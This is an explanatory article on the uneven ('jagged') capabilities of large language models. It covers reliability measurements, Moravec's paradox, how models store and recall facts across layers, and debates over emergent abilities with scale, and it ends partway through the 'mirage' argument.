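# Surprising and Erratic Capabilities of Large Language Models

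## How language models answer, and what makes an ability surprising or erratic

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer questions on a very wide range of subjects within seconds, and they sometimes solve problems nobody expected them to solve. They also fail at things most people find easy. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later, as Metz reported in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), a software engineer in Sri Lanka asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they told him to walk.

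### From text to answers

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model is a stack of layers of arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Running the input through all the layers once, which is called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes. When a model names the capital of Mongolia without searching for it, the answer comes from its weights, not from a database of facts. Researchers call facts stored in the weights parametric knowledge.

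Training sets a model's weights, beginning with a stage called pretraining. The model predicts each next token in text from web pages, books and computer code, and developers adjust the weights slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, these small adjustments add up. A model can better complete "the capital of Mongolia is" if its weights encode the fact, and can better continue a proof or a program if they encode how to do so. Developers don't specify which abilities the model should learn at this stage, which is one reason they can't tell in advance which ones it will have.

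A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave much like an assistant, so developers train it further on sample conversations. They then use human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. More recently, developers have added verifiable rewards, where the model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, an automatic checker grades each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to the right answers. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka names human feedback as the focus of development in 2022 and verifiable rewards as the focus in 2025, with pretraining still the foundation.

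Training with verifiable rewards also changed what models' answers look like. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they have worked it out (quoted in Willison, 2025). The working that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought, and a model that has learned in training to write long ones is called a reasoning model. The working helps because a single forward pass does a limited amount of computation, and later passes can use the text that earlier passes produced.

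Many systems also use tools. The model writes a search query or a few lines of code, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model that works through a task in repeated steps like this is usually called an agent. Whether a model can multiply two ten-digit numbers may therefore depend on whether it answers in a single pass, uses a chain of thought or has a calculator.

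### Capability, score and surprise

A test score is one test's measurement of a capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions. The two differ more often than league tables suggest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When only the 26 sound tasks were counted, the same agents scored higher across the board, and their stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that solves a task but is graded against a wrong answer key looks overconfident. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, most obviously through contamination, when the test questions or close copies of them were in its training data.

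A result is surprising when it differs from what somebody expected beforehand, so a claim of surprise is incomplete unless it includes who expected what. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, observed that language models were unexpectedly good at generating ideas while some of them struggled with basic maths. That is surprising to anyone who expects machines to be good at sums and bad at ideas. An engineer who knows that the model writes a number token by token, without a calculator, might have predicted the mistakes in maths. If nobody wrote down an expectation in advance, the surprise, or the lack of it, may be hindsight.

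An ability can be surprising and perfectly dependable. "Erratic" is a separate complaint, and people use it for three different things.

### Three kinds of erratic behaviour

The kind of erratic performance that gets the most attention is when a model completes one task but fails at a similar-looking one that a person would have judged equally difficult. The model may do this every time, in which case it is consistent and the observer has misjudged how difficult the tasks are for it.

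Performance on a task can also change with its wording. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, and a dependable agent should treat them alike. To test this, Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. Sensitivity to wording varied considerably across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the latest ones did modestly better. Oddly, most of the same agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random. The ratio probably understates the problem because it compares totals, so a new failure on one paraphrased task can be offset by a new success on another.

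A model can also give different answers when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software should always take the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, using temperature zero except for reasoning models, which do not offer the setting and were left at the default. Outcomes still varied. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order can shift with the load on the server. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

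They measure a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeds. This is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Average consistency across tasks was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each (the software around the model), so the scores may not carry over to other settings.

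### Two models that both score 90%

Suppose two models each get 90% on the same large set of tasks. The "scattered" model fails at random on one run in ten, whatever the type of task. The "blind-spot" model always fails on one type of task, which makes up a tenth of the set, and never fails on the others. Nobody has told the user about this type.

| | Scattered model | Blind-spot model |
|---|---|---|
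| Accuracy on the whole set | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency, average of (2p − 1)² | 0.64 | 1 |
| Accuracy by majority vote over three runs | 97.2% | 90% |
| Accuracy for a user who never meets the hidden type | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy for a user with half their work of that type | 90% | 50% |

Any answer from the scattered model might be wrong, but repeating the question catches most of the errors, and every user gets the published 90% accuracy. The blind-spot model repeats its wrong answers, so asking again doesn't catch an error and makes it look confirmed. The accuracy a user gets may also differ from the published score, because the test may contain a different mix of work. But once the user finds the type of task the model fails on and stops delegating it, the model makes no errors on the rest. Users of the scattered model cannot avoid its errors this way, because the errors are not confined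 to one type of task.

Running twenty tasks once each does little to tell the two models apart, since either model passes all twenty about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). Rerunning the failed tasks is far more informative, because the scattered model passes nine in ten of them on the second attempt, while the blind-spot model fails them all again. This works only if the trial included the type of task that the blind-spot model fails. Real models mix both patterns, and as Rabanser and colleagues point out, average accuracy cannot separate them. They add that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output, but unacceptable when it runs alone.

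In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models blind spots mathematically. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task at x between neighboring known points a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a), which is zero at either end and largest in the middle of the gap. Longer gaps therefore have larger errors on average, and a user's task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one because long gaps take up more of the line.

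Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate at most 6 metres should stay off, even though the average span is only 5. Someone who can see the pylons can use the short spans and skip the long ones. If the builders double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why odd failures persist while average scores rise.

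This is theory and includes no measurements of actual models. The gap between 5 and 6.8 also depends on a benchmark that counts every span once. A test drawn at random from the user's own work would not have that bias, but few users have such a test.

### Moravec's paradox

Researchers noticed long before language models existed that different tasks are hard for people and machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec argued that this contrast, which became known as Moravec's paradox, comes from evolution. Seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has refined these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought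 is recent and feels hard mainly because people are not very good at it.

Moravec also saw this deficit in purely intellectual programs. He wrote in *The Universal Robot* that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

A weaker form of the claim is easier to defend. Erdil (2024) says in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

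Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and one of Rabanser's co-authors, rejects the paradox as a rule for prediction. He argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it, and that the pattern comes from which tasks researchers choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. If those tasks are left out, the rest will show a reversal whether or not the paradox is true. He also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem for machines, where performance improved sharply around 2012.

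The selection argument is a good argument against the strong version, that the harder a task is for humans, the easier it is for machines. It is weaker against Erdil's version, that human difficulty is merely a poor guide to machine difficulty.

Language models don't fit Moravec's pattern well. Narayanan lists tic-tac-toe among the tasks that are easy for everybody, since any programmer can write a program that plays it perfectly. Yet in 2024 Karpathy listed it among the things that leading language models got wrong. Arithmetic, a strength of computers in Moravec's account, was another weak spot. Whether a task is "easy for AI" depends on which AI, and language models are uneven even within the work with words and symbols that Moravec thought computers were good at.

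### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a September 2023 working paper on management consultants who did realistic tasks with and without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The frontier separates tasks where AI help improves people's work from those where it makes the work worse. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on either side.

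Karpathy posted the words "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. His examples in *Jagged Intelligence* included models that solved complex maths problems but misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, and miscounted the letter r in "barrier". O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Ethan Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the consultants paper, which he had co-written. Karpathy answered that this was exactly what he meant and that he might have come across the phrase before. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired Karpathy, although news reports often credit him alone with coining the phrase. Karpathy did not consider the problems fundamental and expected his examples to become dated. Metz reported that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out were gone by April 2026.

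The two phrases have similar but distinct meanings. Karpathy was describing the model on its own, while Dell'Acqua and colleagues were describing how well people do with AI help. A task can therefore be outside Dell'Acqua and colleagues' frontier partly because users trust a bad answer.

Both comparisons measure models against people. Karpathy wrote that some things work very well and others fail badly "by human standards", whereas people's abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A pocket calculator is extremely uneven by human standards, but it doesn't surprise people because they don't expect it to hold a conversation. Chatbots talk like people, so users expect them to have a person's other abilities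 too.

No person is equally good at everything either, so Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare a model with the aggregate results of many people and count it as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as theirs. They leave open whether those people should be typical adults or experts, and the choice can change whether a model counts as smooth. They also use people working unaided as the baseline, although people at work have calculators and search engines, and many models now do too.

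## How a model stores a fact and recalls it in one pass, 2019–2026

Until about 2019, programs that answered factual questions had to look the answers up. Some used a knowledge base, a database of facts in a fixed form such as "Dante, born in, Florence". Others searched a large collection of documents and then read the results. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether language models had picked up facts simply by learning to predict text.

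The researchers turned known facts into sentences with one word missing and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The best model was BERT-large, which had 340 million weights and had learned to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia and a collection of books. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time on average. A program built to extract facts from text scored 33.8%, but the researchers had given it sentences containing the facts. BERT-large did best, at 74.5%, on relations that pair each item with only one other, such as countries and their capitals. On a smaller set of facts about people, it got only 1.4% of birth dates right.

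Some of this was guesswork. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact scored 22.0%. *CoLAKE* (2020) reported that a smaller BERT scored 32.5% on the Wikidata test but 23.3% on a version without the easy-to-answer facts. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to occur together.

A few months later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) ran a harder test in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. They gave real questions to T5, a Google model that writes out its answers, with nothing to consult. They called this closed-book question answering, after the kind of exam. The model learned the format from example questions and answers. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz-league websites, scores rose steadily with size, from 29.1% at 220 million weights to 50.1% at 11 billion. Further training on filling in missing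 names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the largest model's score to 60.5%.

On a set of questions people had typed into web searches, one version of T5 scored 42.8%, slightly above the 42.4% of the best system that could search documents, but it scored below such systems on TriviaQA. Automatic marking also understated its accuracy on a third set of questions. When researchers read 150 answers marked wrong, they found that only 62% were wrong. The rest included correct answers worded differently from the answer key and answers to questions nobody could answer without knowing the date.

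### One fact through the layers

T5 had no access to documents, so the facts had to come from its weights. Explaining how the model recalls them requires more detail about what a layer does.

A model keeps a long list of numbers for every token in the text, called the token's representation. Each layer adds two updates to it. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately:

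new representation = old representation + attention update + MLP update

Only attention moves information between tokens, so researchers can find out which information an answer needs by blocking attention at particular layers and seeing how the answer changes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* with two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple".

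Recall starts at "Music", the last token of the subject and the first at which the model has the whole name. The MLPs in the early and middle layers add many kinds of information about Beats Music to this token's representation. They cannot single out the owner yet, because a token receives information only from the tokens before it, and "is owned by" comes later.

Geva and colleagues checked what a representation held by converting it into words with the same step that turns the last layer's output into a prediction. For "Iron Man", the top words at GPT-2's layer 40 included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, Tony and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the MLP updates in ten consecutive early layers reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention updates instead reduced it by less than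 30%.

Meanwhile the last token, "by", gathers information about the relation from the words outside the subject. Blocking its attention to those words cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject cut it by up to 60%, with the effect appearing in later layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

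In the upper layers, attention at the last position then extracts the owner from the information the model has gathered at "Music". The right word typically ranked about 1,000th in the subject's representation, but the attention update ranked it first in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts. Some attention weights also encode particular pairs of subjects and answers, so attention does more than move information between positions.

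The researchers found no such attention update for nearly a third of the prompts, so the three steps do not explain every correct answer. They also studied only successful recall, and converting a middle layer into words gives an approximate picture of its contents.

### Causal tracing and what it locates

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had tried to pin facts down more precisely a year earlier. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

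1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every token's representation at every layer.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. It has lost much of the information about which building the sentence describes, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved representation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that representation carried information the answer needed.

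*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a very similar example, in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The average effect is smaller. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the representation of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 points by restoring only the MLP updates at that token, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

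If an MLP stores a fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Geva and others had observed in 2021 that an MLP can work like a memory with keys and values. Its first set of weights turns the input into a key k, and its second set, a matrix W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which holds the stored information. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, Meng and colleagues worked out a new value v* that produced that answer. They then changed W so that Wk = v* for the Space Needle's key, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. On a standard test, models edited this way gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

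Hase and colleagues showed that successful edits are weak evidence for the tracing results, because where tracing locates a fact has little to do with where editing works best. They compared the two locations for 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. Tracing put many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, yet edits at layer 6 had an average success score of 99%. The score was above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

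The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the changed weights stored the fact, since a strong enough change in one layer may override what the others contribute. The tracing results still show where information the answer depends on is present during a run, but not which weights put it there or how many layers contributed.

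Models also differ in how much they rely on MLPs and attention to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with no MLPs at all. These stored as much as ordinary models when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but less when each appeared only 100 times. It seems that some models store facts in MLPs but the transformer design does not require it.

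### Why an obscure fact takes no longer

The model recalls a fact in a single forward pass. GPT-J runs a prompt about the capital of France through the same 28 layers as a prompt about a little-known village. The representation of the subject passes through the same weights each time, with no one-by-one search through stored facts, and the output reflects whatever those weights encode about the subject.

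As a rule of thumb, a pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. GPT-J has 6 billion weights, so it needs roughly 12 billion operations per token, which modern chips do in a fraction of a second. The number is the same whether the fact is famous or obscure. The systems that Roberts and colleagues compared with T5 also had to search a collection of documents and then read a long one, steps that T5 skipped.

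A longer question or answer does take more computation, and a reasoning model may write more before it answers an obscure question.

A model can store more facts without making each pass slower. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 alternatives that used 8.8% of its weights at a time. Its capacity for facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size.

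A forward pass, unlike a search, always produces an output, even when the model's weights don't encode the fact. Roberts and colleagues noticed that T5 made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

### How many facts fit

One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying a person's birthplace among 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

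Allen-Zhu and Li used this to measure how much a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and drew each person's details at random from fixed lists, so a model could get them right only by learning them. Besides a name, each person had one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects of study and 263 employers. The employer determined the city where the person worked, so that added nothing. Leaving out the name, one biography contains

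log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

After training, they measured how uncertain the model still was about each detail, subtracted that from the total and divided by the number of parameters, or weights. Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could also answer questions about the facts.

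At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per biography, that is about 294 million biographies, or nearly 1.8 billion details. If each fact came up only 100 times in training, the total would be half that. Allen-Zhu and Li think 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. But nobody has counted the bits in those, and the models they tested were much smaller than 7 billion parameters.

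Real training data also contains junk. When junk made up seven-eighths of the data, the models' capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, the same 7-billion-parameter model would have room for about 7 million biographies. Adding a label similar to a website's name to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. The models learned on their own to prioritize storing the labeled text.

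In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. They measured how much a model had memorised by how many fewer bits it took to encode the strings with the model's help than without it. This amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much more data they added. Storing each parameter in twice as many bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

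| Estimate | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Facts in invented biographies | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Facts in invented biographies | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |

These numbers depend on the task and the amount of training. Repeating a string takes less capacity than answering a question about a fact that appeared in many different wordings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the random-data test to make models memorise random labels, and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

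Even at the highest estimate, a model can't keep a copy of everything it has read. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments with ordinary text, models memorised until they were full, then retained less about individual passages as they learned patterns that applied to many.

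Estimates of what a model would need to store a large collection of facts are rough. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising everything in Wikidata would take about one trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Common facts and rare ones

Even when a model has room for a fact, whether it learns the fact depends heavily on how often it appears in the training data. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. Accuracy rose with the number of such documents, across several sets of questions and in models with up to 176 billion parameters. The study reports evidence that the documents cause the improvement and are not just a sign that a question is easy.

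Larger models did better on rare facts, but by one estimate they would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them. Letting a model look up documents reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same pattern in GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2-70B. Both were most accurate on popular people and things, and least accurate on obscure ones. Even for a group of extremely popular subjects, GPT-4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly and Llama 2-70B 19%. Models released since 2023 may score much higher. Still, the link between size and recall has stayed strong enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tries to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall.

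Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better when the answer was common in its training data, but a common subject did not help. This would be expected if the model were partly guessing familiar words. Counting documents that contain both the subject and the answer is a better test of whether the model had a chance to learn the fact. Even then, a model that learns a fact in one direction may not be able to recall it in the other, which is called the reversal curse.

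### Two facts in one pass

"What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is a two-hop question. To answer it, a model needs to recall that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, although the word "Texas" isn't in the question. A model can write down "Texas" in a chain of thought, but one that answers straight away has to combine the two facts in a single pass.

Anthropic's researchers traced this example inside their model Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found patterns of activity that represented Texas. When they replaced these with the patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the unnamed state to produce its answer. They also found a pathway in the model from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

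Two-hop recall is hard to test because a model may link the subject directly to the answer. Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so a model could connect them without using Texas. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, along with those a model could guess. When the best models could recall both facts separately, they combined them about 80% of the time if the unnamed link was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year, as in asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an actress was born.

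In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled out shortcuts by training models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts. When the two facts appeared in separate documents, the models could combine them in a chain of thought but did no better than chance without one. They succeeded without a chain of thought if both facts had appeared in the same document. A 2025 revision added that they could also combine an invented fact with a real one this way. Models can therefore do two-hop recall in one pass, but having both facts in the weights is not enough to ensure it.

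The layer-by-layer account suggests that this happens because a model may identify Texas only in its later layers, after the layers that would have supplied facts about Texas have run. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that fit this explanation, in which copying a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one improved answers.

Their own results complicate it. They gave GPT-J and Llama 3 8B questions that needed up to four facts, and checked when each name in the chain became readable by copying a representation into a separate prompt and looking at what the model wrote about it. If a model works through the chain in order, the first link should be readable before the final answer.

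For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the first link could be read from the subject's last token at layer 4.6 on average, before the answer could be read from the question's last token at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions the order was reversed, with the answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first link at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers retrieve many loosely related facts at once, including some from further along the chain, and that attention in later layers selects among them. An early trace of the answer may be little more than a good guess from the wording, and the model may not be using it yet.

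They also found that models often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop questions for which it could recall every fact separately. The older GPT-J correctly answered 44% and 19%. Some of those correct answers may have come from direct associations, like the one between Dallas and Austin.

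## Abilities that appeared with scale, and whether they were sudden, 2020–2026

T5's score on quiz questions rose steadily as researchers made the model larger. Arithmetic improved less steadily. Nobody had set out to teach OpenAI's GPT-3 arithmetic, but in 2020 it could add three-digit numbers, which models less than a tenth of its size could hardly do.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its weights for every token. Developers usually prepared a model for a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. A prompt might contain several English words with their French translations, followed by an English word for the model to translate. The researchers called this few-shot learning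 and usually gave between 10 and 100 examples. They also tested the model with one example, and with only an instruction.

GPT-3 did better when it was given examples. On TriviaQA, the quiz questions that T5 had also answered, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. For arithmetic, the researchers generated 2,000 random problems of each type and counted only exact answers as correct.

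| Problem | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Next largest version, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% | About half |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% | About half |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | Under 10% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% | Under 10% |
| Four-digit addition or subtraction | 25–26% | Under 10% |
| Five-digit addition or subtraction | 9–10% | Under 10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% | Under 10% |

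The answers might have been in GPT-3's training data, so Brown and colleagues searched the data for the three-digit test problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem and would have missed others, such as numbers set out in columns. But the model also made mistakes like failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

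The researchers left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it already knew. Their best evidence for learning came from invented word puzzles. Given 100 examples, the model recovered 66.9% of words that had random punctuation inserted between their letters. Given only an instruction, it could rarely solve any of the puzzles. No version of the model, even the largest, could read a word spelled backwards.

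### Steady loss, abrupt abilities

On most tasks, GPT-3's performance improved fairly smoothly with model size. Arithmetic was an exception, and Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that such exceptions were a general feature of these models.

Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changes predictably with scale. For a single token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. When developers increase a model's size, training data and computation together, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Developers can therefore estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

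Researchers could not predict how well a larger model would do on a particular task. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, guessing scores 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when they doubled from 68 to 138 billion weights.

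A model's average loss is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. One task is a tiny part of what a model learns, so performance on it can change quickly with little effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in a million in the training text is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives the correct digit rises from 0.1 to 1, its average loss falls by ln 10 divided by a million, or about 0.000002, which is too small to see on a graph of the loss.

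### Emergent abilities and BIG-bench

Later in 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

Many reported cases of abilities appearing with scale came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers contributed because they thought language models could not yet do them. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models of 2022 averaged below 20 on a scale where a human expert should score close to 100. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training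 computation, then improved sharply, GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. Performance improved in a similar way on unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

| Task | Model | Weights at which it rose above chance | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
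| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a Google model of the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance with 540 billion weights, though not with 62 billion. In this case, experts had drawn the wrong conclusion from smaller models about what more scale would do.

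Some techniques also became useful only in large models. Asking a model for a chain of thought did not improve its answers to maths word problems until the model had about 68 billion weights.

Better data or a better training method can give a smaller model an ability previously seen only in larger ones, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability appears at a fixed size. Chinchilla succeeded on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's weights and about as much computation, because DeepMind had trained it on more text. The version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model twice its size had not.

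"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" listed BIG-bench tasks that no model could yet do but that might emerge later, including difficult mathematics and chess. GPT-4 later matched or beat the human score on 17 of 23 especially hard BIG-bench tasks, and by 2025 models were solving olympiad problems. Training for reasoning had changed a great deal in between, so scale alone does not explain those results.

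### What happens when five tokens must all be right

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggested in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a model's outputs usually improve smoothly with size, and that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score those outputs.

Their argument starts from the power law. If a model has N weights, its loss per token on some task might be

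loss = (c / N)^a,

where c and a are positive constants. Since loss is −ln p, the probability of getting one token right is

p = e^(−loss).

Both change gradually as N grows. Suppose the answer is L tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L.

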